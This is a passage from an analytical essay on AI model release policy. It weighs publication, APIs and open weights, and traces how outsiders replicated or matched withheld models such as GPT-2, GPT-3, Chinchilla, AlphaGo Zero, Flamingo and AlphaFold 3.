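Whether controlled access is worth its drawbacks depends partly on who would benefit from publication. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compared how much publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people who want to prevent misuse. They first considered what each side would have known without it. A capable attacker may have discovered the published knowledge independently, and an incapable one can't use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in between, whom they place in a "Goldilocks zone".

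Each part of a release helps different groups. A new scientific insight is especially useful to skilled groups that could not quite have found it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, and weights help people who can't afford the training. DeepMind published the insight behind Chinchilla but kept the weights, so it gave the most help to the laboratories best placed to compete with it and the least to universities, small companies and petty fraudsters. Demis Hassabis's remark that DeepMind "weren't the only people to know" was about what those laboratories would have learned anyway.

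Publication helps defenders only if they can act on what they learn. Software companies can often fix a newly discovered flaw within weeks and send the correction to users automatically, which is why security researchers favour disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI misuse is so easy to fix. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. The attack exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Detection tools help in some cases, but attackers can train their systems to evade them, and screening every phone call would be expensive and intrusive.

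They concluded tentatively that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their analysis leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so it can't show by itself that a developer should withhold a model. It is also more convincing for fraud than for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own software. That defensive use is one reason to give a powerful cyber model to defenders first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

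Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had done more good than harm up to 2023, but they argued for restricting later models that might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They thought releasing such models openly would help attackers more than defenders, because attackers could remove the safeguards and train the model further while defenders were still looking for flaws. They recommended that developers consider staged release or special access for researchers and auditors, and that the public have more say in how AI is developed and governed.

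They also wrote that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level of danger that would justify such restrictions. On that view, the risk of extreme harm was no reason to withhold Chinchilla, which was weaker than that year's leading models. That risk is a much better reason for caution with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated as critical for cybersecurity in September 2026.

### The case for open weights

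Solaiman says the concentration of power is one of the most prominent arguments for giving people access to models. Only a few organisations can afford to train the most powerful ones. If they also control all use of them, they decide what everyone else may ask, which research is acceptable and whose values the safeguards reflect. An API does little to change this, because the company still decides what access customers get. With open weights, users can stop dealing with the company and keep the model, and researchers can publish results that embarrass the company without fear of losing access.

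Open release also avoids waste. If five groups each spend $5 million to rebuild a withheld model, they spend $25 million on something that already exists. With the original weights, they could spend that money on studying or improving the model. This benefit is largest for a model like Chinchilla, which many people had good reasons to examine and which now seems to pose little danger.

Shevlane answers the argument about power by distinguishing between freedom and control. Open weights let each user do as they like with the model but give nobody a say in what others do with it. People who are already powerful may also benefit most. For example, an employee can download surveillance software but can't make the boss submit to it. If the aim is democratic control, governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access and require companies to follow them.

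This argument is a good reply to the claim that open release automatically spreads power evenly. It is weaker against someone who wants protection from a single supplier, because a free alternative lets customers leave that supplier even if they have no say in decisions. The argument also depends on public institutions supervising access well. When the US government approved the first 20 or so partners for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the company no longer decided alone, but the public had no obvious part in the decision.

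Some researchers defend openness by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, if many groups could each release the model, withholding it only delays a release that is bound to happen. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, because otherwise every developer can use the others as an excuse. Their advice is sound if others are likely to follow the same rule. A developer that expects a determined competitor to release an equivalent in six months gains six months by withholding. That delay may help a lot if banks and hospitals use it to repair their software, but very little if nobody prepares.

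### What the case histories can test

If demand from users drives replication, outsiders should rush to build equivalents of well-known withheld models, then lose interest when an API opens. If researchers drive it, they should keep building open versions after an API opens and stop gradually once comparable weights are available. Rivals should keep building their own versions regardless of what access the developer offers. If well-funded laboratories replicate withheld models and API models at the same pace, the form of access matters less than the rule suggests. These comparisons will be imperfect because developers tend to open APIs for their most commercially promising models, which others would want to match anyway.

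The timing of new projects can help separate these explanations. A burst of projects soon after a paper would suggest that the published method was enough to prompt them, while a burst after the public first tries a model would suggest that the API advertised it. Cost should also have a clear effect on timing, with outsiders copying cheap models within months under almost any policy and expensive ones only once several groups can pay for the training.

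If the unilateralist's curse applies, the first open equivalent will come from a group more optimistic about release than most others that could have built one. Testing this requires finding the groups that built an equivalent, or could have, but chose not to release one. They are easy to miss because they have little reason to announce that decision.

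## Case histories of language models: GPT-2, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla

Lack of access doesn't seem to be the main reason people rebuild models. Two groups set out to rebuild GPT-3, although OpenAI opened an API to the model's first customers within weeks of publishing the paper. DeepMind gave the public no access to Gopher or Chinchilla, yet nobody seems to have announced an attempt to rebuild either at full size. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages, attracted several attempts within months.

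Much of the evidence comes from two sets of interviews. For his thesis, Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, including people who had rebuilt GPT-2. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers GPT-3 and the models that followed it.

### How Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3

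Cottier wrote case studies of GPT-3 and eight other models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, generated text one token at a time and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Seven of the nine qualified. He included the other two, which were clearly weaker, because they were interesting for other reasons. He gathered dates, costs, team sizes and release decisions from public documents, and interviewed or emailed roughly 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

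He distinguished replication from "incremental research", in which a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better model. To count as a replication, a new model had to have the same architecture as the original and score within 2% of it on the same benchmarks. This definition is demanding about performance but allows different training data.

Many of his figures are subjective estimates, usually a best guess with a range that he was 90% confident contained the true value. For example, he estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million. He warned that the ranges often span a factor of ten and that many of his main conclusions rest on argument and intuition. Colleagues reviewed the study but did not check all of its reasoning. The dates and release decisions are therefore much more certain than his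 estimates of what would have happened if a developer had acted differently.

### GPT-2 and the first replicas

OpenAI described GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce fake news and other deceptive text. It released larger versions in steps, ending with the full model in November. There was no API, so for about nine months outsiders could not use the full model.

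The model was fairly easy to rebuild. The training text came from the public web, OpenAI had published some of the code, and the computing would have cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 at cloud prices, according to Shevlane.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who later helped lead EleutherAI, announced that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and had never worked with that type of model before. He told Shevlane that he had suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed, and that the secrecy was part of the attraction. "It was much cooler to do something scary," he said. His model turned out to be much weaker than the original, and he never released it.

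Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published their replica in August. They presented it as a test of OpenAI's policy and concluded that an attacker could easily have done the same. They trained ten models, and the first was the best. On tests of text prediction, it generally did slightly worse than OpenAI's largest version but better than the second largest, which was the largest OpenAI had released by then.

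Google gave both projects free computing, worth about $43,000 for Leahy and $500,000 for the Brown students. Gokaslan thought Google wanted research that would show off its own processors, which compete with NVIDIA's. According to him, the head of the Google programme was happy to help but asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention. OpenAI's secrecy led these students to rebuild GPT-2, and Google's support let them afford it. But Gokaslan thought a patient person could have trained the model for less than $10,000, so the subsidy may have mattered more for speed than for whether anyone could do it.

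In May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a family of models similar to GPT-2 that they had trained to write and detect fake news. They sent the largest to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that withholding such models was the bigger danger because defenders could not study them. In September Salesforce, a business software company, released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that let users choose the style of the text. An OpenAI employee admitted that the spread of such models contributed to the company's decision to release the full GPT-2 in November. Shevlane estimated that the staged release kept a comparable model from malicious users for four to seven months.

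Shevlane also found groups that trained similar models but held them back, and such cases are needed to test the unilateralist's curse. The AI company Hugging Face promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's schedule even though it thought OpenAI had overestimated the risk. Leahy was still inclined to publish after a call with OpenAI's policy chief, but a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, then persuaded him that publishing would weaken a useful norm of caution.

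Several groups held back, but it took only one to put a comparable model online, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Gokaslan and Cohen seem to have been influenced at least as much by the thought that restraint was useless, since the model was so easy to rebuild, as by optimism about the consequences.

### GPT-3 and the demand for weights

EleutherAI started in July 2020 to create a public replication of GPT-3. Its first members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They wanted the public to be able to use and study such a model, so that its dangers would not be hidden inside companies, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account by members of the group.

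Over the next year and a half, EleutherAI released a series of increasingly large models, ending with GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. It was then the largest English language model whose weights anyone could download, but it fell short of the group's original aim, with only about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and less than a fifth of its training compute. The group's main difficulty was getting enough hardware. Google's free programme could not supply the machines for a model of GPT-3's size, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up on building one. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, then offered its processors in return for help with testing them, but the global chip shortage delayed their delivery.

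In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) criticized developers for treating nearly all large models, not just GPT-3, as their own property. Developers kept the models behind a commercial API, shared them only on request or gave outsiders no access. The group wanted open weights for research on safety and on how models work internally, and published partly trained versions of its model so that others could study how a model changes during training. The researchers also thought companies were inconsistent in calling these models too dangerous for others while continuing to use them. In their view, the companies and governments that could afford to train such a model were far more likely to do large-scale harm with it than a random individual.

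Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) presents the model as a way to give researchers weights they couldn't get through APIs. Meta aimed to roughly match GPT-3's size and performance, and largely copied its published settings. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for OPT-175B.

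OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tests when given no worked examples, but lagged somewhat when given some. Cottier calculated that it scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, so it only just met the 2% limit in his definition of a replication. He admitted that this limit was somewhat arbitrary. With a limit of 1%, nobody would have replicated GPT-3 by the time he finished the study.

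OPT also differed from GPT-3 in ways these averages don't show. It was much better at recognising hate speech but showed slightly more bias on a test of stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues suspected that both differences came partly from the unmoderated Reddit discussions in its training data. Studying OPT may therefore reveal little about why GPT-3 produces a particular stereotype, although it is useful for more general questions about models of that size.

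Meta's researchers spent only a small part of the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B working on their model. Cottier counted 78 days of work, including 33 days of training. The project appears to have begun in late 2021, and by then hardware had improved and other developers had published useful software. The delay therefore depended more on when a well-funded company decided to build an open GPT-3 than on how long the work took.

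BLOOM followed in July 2022. BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained this 176-billion-parameter model for three and a half months on a supercomputer funded by the French government, according to *BLOOM* (2022). When it released the model, BigScience complained that universities, non-profits and small companies could hardly create or study large language models, because only a few industrial laboratories had full access to them. Anyone could download BLOOM without applying. Cottier did not count BLOOM as a replication of GPT-3, although the two were about the same size, because BigScience designed BLOOM to handle many languages and did not try to copy GPT-3 closely.

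Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models that companies and their partners developed before OPT, including Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM, AI21's Jurassic-1 and several models from China and South Korea. None seems to have been an explicit attempt to copy GPT-3, and none of the developers made the weights widely available. This is the behavior to expect from rivals that want a model under their own control. GPT-3's API did not stop them from building their own models, and they had no reason to reproduce GPT-3 exactly when they could improve on it.

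### No known attempt to rebuild Gopher

DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not describe it publicly for another year. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published about nine months sooner, and thought it waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Outsiders could not try to rebuild Gopher during that year because they did not know it existed.

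No group appears to have announced an attempt to rebuild Gopher afterwards. A company could have tried in private, but there was little reason to. The Chinchilla paper came out less than four months after the Gopher paper, and anyone who could afford to rebuild Gopher would have done better to use Chinchilla's newer method. The research groups that most wanted open weights were already working on models about the size of GPT-3.

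The lack of an API also made Gopher less useful as a target for replication. Someone trying to copy GPT-3 could run the same test on the original and the copy. Zhang and colleagues did this when OPT fell behind on one reading test, and they could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even when they tested GPT-3 itself. They concluded that the two groups had probably run the test differently. For Gopher and Chinchilla, they had only DeepMind's reported scores. Black and colleagues compared their model only with models the public could use, so their results included neither Gopher nor Chinchilla.

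### CarperAI's plan for a "chinchilla-optimal" model

The closest thing to an open Chinchilla project came from CarperAI, a laboratory within EleutherAI. In October 2022, CarperAI announced that it would release a "chinchilla-optimal" language model trained to follow instructions. EleutherAI and the start-up Multi would train the model, the companies Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect human ratings of its answers, and Hugging Face would host the finished model.

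"Chinchilla-optimal" means that the developers planned to balance the model's size and training text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, not that they planned to replicate Chinchilla. A model of almost any size can meet that description. The announcement's complaint that existing models were "either locked behind APIs or not released" referred to models that companies had trained with human feedback, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. CarperAI wanted an open model of that kind and used DeepMind's finding because it was the best available advice on how to train one.

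The announcement described the model in one place as already trained and in others as a future project. According to The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3*, the team was still looking for volunteers, so the work can't have been far along. The planned model does not appear to have come out. In April 2023, CarperAI and Stability AI, one of its backers, released StableVicuna, a chatbot trained with human feedback. They built it on a version of LLaMA, which Meta had published two months earlier, so they did not have to train a language model from scratch.

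Cerebras, a maker of AI processors, applied DeepMind's finding more directly. In March 2023 it published seven models trained with the recommended balance of model size and training text. The largest had 13 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Chinchilla. The models showed that the method worked on public data, but they did not come close to Chinchilla's performance.

### LLaMA-65B matched Chinchilla without copying it

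Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, eleven months after the Chinchilla paper. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, its training took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, slightly fewer than Chinchilla's.

Meta's researchers compared LLaMA-65B directly with DeepMind's reported scores and described it as competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM. On HellaSwag, a test that asks a model to choose the sensible continuation of a passage, LLaMA-65B scored 84.2% and Chinchilla 80.8%. On MMLU, the exam-style test that had established Chinchilla's reputation, LLaMA-65B scored 63.4%, about four points below Chinchilla. The researchers suggested that this was because they had trained it on too few books and academic papers. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, scored 68.9% on MMLU, higher than Chinchilla.

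The largest LLaMA model is close to Chinchilla in size, amount of training text and compute, but it is a case of matching rather than replication. Meta's researchers made their own design choices and used only publicly available data, whereas much of DeepMind's dataset was private. They built on DeepMind's finding that developers had been using too little text, but they also wanted models that would take little compute to run, so they deliberately went beyond the point at which training is most efficient. They trained the smallest version, with about 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, roughly seven times as much text as the Chinchilla recipe would recommend for a model of that size. The resulting models were more useful to most people than a faithful copy of Chinchilla would have been.

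Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous discussion forum, and copies spread quickly. Cottier had left leaks out of his study because they did not seem to have played a part up to then. For a few months after the leak, the easiest way for many people to get a model comparable with Chinchilla was to download an unauthorised copy.

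### Comparing the cases

The delays in the table run from the original paper's publication to the first comparable model whose weights outsiders could obtain, even if they had to apply for them.

| Original model | Initial access | Known attempts to rebuild it | First match with weights for outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | None until the last stage of release | Leahy; Gokaslan and Cohen | Gokaslan and Cohen's replica, August 2019 | 6 months |
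| GPT-3 | API without weights | GPT-NeoX; OPT | OPT-175B, May 2022, on request | 23 months |
| Gopher | None | None known | LLaMA-65B, February 2023, on request | 14 months |
| Chinchilla | None | None at full size; CarperAI planned to use its method | LLaMA-65B, February 2023, on request (behind on MMLU) | 11 months |

Closed models caught up much sooner, as PaLM did with Chinchilla within weeks.

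GPT-3 had an API almost from the start and still attracted the clearest replication attempts, which suggests that an API does not remove the incentive to replicate. Under the decision rule, part of the explanation is that researchers wanted the weights, which the API did not provide. The rule doesn't explain why the same researchers neglected Gopher and Chinchilla, which had neither public weights nor an API.

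GPT-3 was also far more famous, partly because of the API. OpenAI had tried to keep the paper from attracting too much attention. An employee told Shevlane that the company's approach was to publish "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, and OpenAI did not introduce it with a blog post. The attention came when API customers posted their demonstrations. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets mentioning GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July 2020. The rate rose from almost none at the start to about 900 every three hours around 20 July, and the most popular tweets showed the model writing working software.

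Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor in speeding up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software. He thought DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and hardware, but had not realised how useful such a model would be. He guessed that knowing about GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He could not tell whether they had learned this from private contacts, the paper or the later excitement. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that DeepMind had begun work on larger language models before GPT-3, which then added "an organizational push".

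EleutherAI's founders set up their online chat server in early July, before the surge in public demonstrations of the API, so the demonstrations can't have given them the idea of rebuilding GPT-3. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI joked that nearly the whole field was unimpressed by GPT-3 when its small group of enthusiasts got together. The demonstrations may later have brought in volunteers and made sponsors more willing to help.

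GPT-2 shows that people will rush to rebuild a model that has no API if it is famous and cheap enough to train. The secrecy itself attracted Leahy. Gopher and Chinchilla were at least as hard to get, but they were much more expensive to train and the public never saw anyone using them. Most likely, restricted access strengthens an existing desire to rebuild a model, and publicity and cost largely determine whether anyone acts on it.

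The four models in the table are too few to establish that others match a withheld model faster than one with an API. Nobody knows how many groups would have tried to rebuild GPT-3 if OpenAI had withheld it, or Chinchilla if DeepMind had opened an API. The models also came out at different times and cost very different amounts. EleutherAI spent a year and a half learning to train large models, and later groups could use its software and data. Meta, for example, trained OPT partly on text from the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of training data. The delays for Gopher and Chinchilla are not independent, because the release of LLaMA ended both.

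Successful projects are also easier to find than abandoned ones. EleutherAI worked in public, so its struggle to reach GPT-3's size is well documented. A university group that considered rebuilding Chinchilla and gave up because of the cost would have had no reason to announce it.

### What open weights changed

Cottier also guessed that access to the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM let models reach the same performance on particular tasks, such as answering questions or summarising documents, half a month sooner, with a range of zero to two months. He expected a larger effect on the amount of research, and thought open weights would at least double the output of studies that depend on them.

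He expected the open models to have little effect on the leading laboratories. These laboratories had already built better models than GPT-3 by the time the open ones appeared, and having another model's weights would not give them the hardware or engineers needed to train a larger one. He was 90% confident that the late publication of training code for such models would speed up a leading developer's future releases by no more than a month. APIs already met many researchers' needs, which limited how much they gained from the weights.

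The effect of open weights seems to depend heavily on the model. This account is plausible for OPT and BLOOM, but less so for LLaMA. OPT-175B came out two years after GPT-3 and needed several expensive processors to run. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version could run on a single processor, and Meta reported that it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Within weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops and researchers had turned it into chatbots. Without the leak, they would probably not have had equally good models of their own only two weeks later.

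Cottier's argument about leading laboratories also depended on open models arriving late. That was no longer a safe assumption by January 2025, when DeepSeek published the weights of R1 about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. DeepSeek also published a detailed description of its training method, which was probably more useful to other large developers than the weights were.

### Cottier's forecast and later events

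In late 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models, which he took to be Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed about their results. He expected them to want to protect their technical lead and commercial secrets, avoid regulators' attention and reduce the risk of misuse. He was 65% confident that Google would openly release fewer of its best language models.

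Later events mostly support him. Every developer in his case studies had published its model's architecture and the main details of training. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, omitted the model's size, training data, compute and training method, citing both competition and safety. Google's report on PaLM 2 two months later also left out the model's size and most of the training details. DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers, reported in 2025, also supports him, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic limited access to some of their most capable models.

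The change had exceptions. Google began releasing the weights of its smaller Gemma models in 2024, and OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025. Neither company released the weights of its best model, so these releases are only weak evidence against the forecast. But Cottier did not say how to measure "more closed on average", and someone who counted small models more heavily might judge the forecast differently.

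Companies also gave many more people access to their leading models through apps and APIs while publishing less about how they had made them, roughly the reverse of what DeepMind did with Chinchilla. Outsiders could test GPT-4 as much as they could afford to, but anyone who wanted to build an equivalent had no published method to follow.

Cottier qualified his first forecast with a second. He expected other developers to keep publishing open models in reaction to this secrecy for at least five years (to late 2027). He was 70% confident that at least one developer would both stay within a year of the leaders and want to spread the technology. Meta and then DeepSeek have fitted that description. After five years, he thought it more likely than not that this source of open models would shrink considerably, either because the leaders had moved too far ahead or because even developers that favoured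 openness considered the best models too dangerous to publish.

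## Case histories from games, images and biology

Outsiders have not rebuilt Gopher or Chinchilla, but they have rebuilt several other systems that Google and DeepMind withheld or restricted. At least five open-source projects set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, which nobody outside DeepMind could use, and about as many set out to reproduce AlphaFold 3, which anyone could use through a website. Together with the image models Imagen and Flamingo, these cases help separate the effect of access on replication from the effects of cost, data and the detail in the original paper.

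### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, in October 2017 but did not release the code or the weights. The program learned from the rules alone by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates who will win and which moves are promising. A search explores those moves several turns ahead and usually finds better ones than the network proposed. Training adjusts the network's estimates to match the moves the search chose and the final result of the game, and the improved network plays the next round of games.

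Anyone could copy this without a private dataset, because the program generates its own. The trouble was how long that would take. On 20 October 2017 Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, worked it out on a mailing list for a single high-end consumer graphics card. His card needed about 9.3 seconds per move, he assumed 200 moves per game, and DeepMind had generated 29 million games:

9.3 × 200 × 29,000,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,700 years

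He asked readers to find a mistake. Another Go programmer, David, replied that the figure looked reasonable. David was writing a commercial program and would be happy with strong amateur play, which he hoped to reach in six months on two cards.

Five days later Pascutto launched Leela Zero and asked volunteers to share the work. According to its project page, the program was a "fairly faithful reimplementation" that lacked only the weights. Google donated computing power to a separate project, Minigo, and later did the same for the students who rebuilt GPT-2.

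Facebook's AI laboratory had far more hardware. It started early in 2018 and released its code and a trained model on 2 May, less than seven months after DeepMind's paper (Tian and Zitnick, 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*). Facebook didn't publish its own paper until February 2019, so measuring the delay between the two papers can make it look more than twice as long.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported in *ELF OpenGo* that Facebook's first model beat four of the world's top 30 professionals by 20 games to 0. The professionals had unlimited time, while the program ran on one processor and took 50 seconds per move. It also beat Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. But Facebook had changed the code during training, so nobody could have reproduced that model. The team trained another from scratch on 2,000 processors. It was about 150 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected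 win rate of about 70% against the first.

No one could play either model against AlphaGo Zero. Tian and colleagues called theirs only "arguably comparable" to the smaller of DeepMind's two versions and did not try to match the larger one, which DeepMind had trained for 40 days. DeepMind had also left out some settings, such as a constant that controls how widely the search explores, so the team had to choose its own values.

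The computation required then fell quickly. In February 2019 David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo. Wu (2019) reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that it overtook Facebook's final model with about 1.4 processor-years of training, compared with about 74. Part of the saving came from searching deeply on only a quarter of the moves, which let the program finish many more games. Wu also trained the network to predict who would own each point on the board at the end, so it could learn where it had lost the game.

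Several other developers, mostly in East Asia, built similar programs and kept them private, as the decision rule predicts for rivals.

### Imagen

Google presented Imagen in May 2022 without releasing it, so outsiders had only the paper. Imagen first converts a text prompt into numbers with T5, a language model whose weights Google had already published. A diffusion model then makes a 64-by-64-pixel image by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time. Two more models enlarge the image to 1,024 by 1,024.

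The start-up Stability AI and its academic partners released Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image model of 2022, in August of that year. It uses a different text model from Imagen's and works on a compressed version of the image, so it needs less computing power to run. The method came from a paper of December 2021, so it can't have been a response to Google's decision to withhold Imagen. But it gave people a free image generator three months after the Imagen paper, and most of them then had little use for a faithful copy of Imagen.

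DeepFloyd, a group within Stability AI, came much closer to replicating Google's Imagen. In April 2023 it released IF, which uses T5 and the same three steps as Imagen. DeepFloyd reported an FID score of 6.66 for IF, compared with the 7.27 Google reported for Imagen. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. IF's first model was about twice the size of Imagen's, and DeepFloyd used different training images, so the similar scores don't mean that the two would produce equally good images from the same prompt.

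### Flamingo, which contained Chinchilla

In April 2022, DeepMind described Flamingo, a model that captions images and answers questions about them. To build it, DeepMind froze the weights of trained language models and added layers that bring in information from images. The largest version, with 80 billion parameters, contained Chinchilla, and two smaller versions contained smaller models trained in the same way. The paper explained how to build the new layers, but outsiders did not have access to Chinchilla, so they could not add the layers to it.

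Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) copied Flamingo's design in *OpenFlamingo* but replaced almost everything else. They used open language models from the MPT and RedPajama families, an open model to process the images, and public web datasets in place of two private ones. They trained versions with 3, 4 and 9 billion parameters on 64 processors. Across seven datasets, the 9-billion version averaged 89% of the performance of the Flamingo model of the same size, and the 3-billion version averaged 85%.

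Gao and colleagues had chosen Flamingo because it learns well from worked examples in its input, but OpenFlamingo was weaker at this, which the average does not show. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, their largest model scored 52.7% with no examples, slightly ahead of Flamingo's 51.8%. With 32 examples, Flamingo rose to 60.4% and OpenFlamingo only to 53.3%. The researchers suspected that the training data was the cause, since most of their text sequences had few images.

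Lack of access to the Chinchilla models may also have contributed, but Gao and colleagues changed the language model, the image model and the data together, so their results don't show how much each change mattered. Small choices also affected performance. Their 4-billion-parameter version often did worse than the 3-billion one, and it differed partly in that the numbers representing two special markers were left at random values. In a small experiment, doing this cut the VQAv2 score without examples from 17.6% to 5.5%.

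In August 2023, Hugging Face released IDEFICS, a full-size equivalent of Flamingo that used Meta's LLaMA as its language model and came in versions of 9 and 80 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, the larger version scored 60.0% on VQAv2, compared with 56.3% for the largest Flamingo. On OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, it scored 45.2%, compared with Flamingo's 50.6%.

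Flamingo therefore took longer to replicate partly because DeepMind had withheld Chinchilla. The first OpenFlamingo model came out in March 2023, a month after LLaMA, and was built on it. IDEFICS followed five months later. A team could have started in 2022 with one of the smaller versions of OPT, which anyone could download, but these were much weaker language models than Chinchilla.

### AlphaFold 3 and its web server

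A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts these shapes. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues), published in Nature on 8 May 2024, describes how the model works. Its inputs are the sequences and chemical structures of the molecules, along with similar sequences from other organisms. A network of 48 blocks computes the relationship between each pair of components. A diffusion model then starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a plausible structure. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures,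 and on predictions from earlier AlphaFold models.

The paper came with detailed pseudocode, which describes the algorithms for human readers but can't be run. DeepMind published no working code or weights. Scientists could use a free website for non-commercial work, but it limited them to ten predictions a day and a restricted list of small molecules.

Within days, ten scientists circulated a protest letter to Nature. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues wrote in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that they could not test one of the paper's central claims because the website did not accept new drug-like molecules. They expected turning the pseudocode into a working program to take "months of effort". One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter.

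Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers factors including biosecurity, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). In such cases, she said, the journal looks for alternatives such as pseudocode. She gave a reasonable defence of publishing the method but did not answer the complaint that nobody could check the results at scale.

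DeepMind also had a commercial reason. It had developed the model with Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, which kept the right to use it commercially. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, said DeepMind had to balance scientists' access against this business, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. The website's limits fit that explanation, because they ruled out the work a competing drug company would most want to do.

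DeepMind responded to the protest by raising the limit to 20 predictions a day and promising to release the model to academics within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes this as inference code, which runs a trained model but doesn't train one. Scientists had to apply for the weights, and Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two or three days. The terms prohibited commercial use, fine-tuning and distillation.

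These restrictions still affect published research. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answers on different processors, makes its own code free for any use. But its AlphaFold 3 predictions are for non-commercial use only, and other researchers must get the weights from DeepMind.

### The open versions of AlphaFold 3

The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the paper. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, followed within months with Protenix, and a laboratory at MIT released Boltz-1 in November.

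*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) attributes the development of Boltz-1 to the non-commercial licence on DeepMind's code. This is unlikely, because the Boltz-1 preprint appeared on 20 November, nine days after the code, and Chai-1 was already two months old. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who co-founded the OpenFold project, had said in June that his group was working on a replication. DeepMind's paper and the limits of its website must have prompted these projects, though the November licence terms gave people a reason to continue them.

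OpenFold took longer because it set out to publish everything another group would need to retrain the model. It released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025. Understanding AI reports that by then the project had used roughly $17 million of donated computing, and that AlQuraishi estimated the training data had cost around $15 million to create. The experimental structures were free, but DeepMind had also trained on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2 predictions, and OpenFold had to generate its own.

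Drug companies helped fund the project because they did not want to depend on Google. An even split of $17 million among the project's 37 backers would be about $460,000 each, probably less than the price of a commercial licence. The backers get early access and a vote on research priorities, but everyone else gets the finished model too.

How closely the copies match the original depends on the test. The PoseBusters benchmark contains 428 proteins with small molecules bound to them, and a prediction succeeds if it places the molecule within 0.2 nanometres of its true position on average. Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77% for Chai-1, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. This shows a match on only one benchmark, and Chai Discovery chose to publicize that result.

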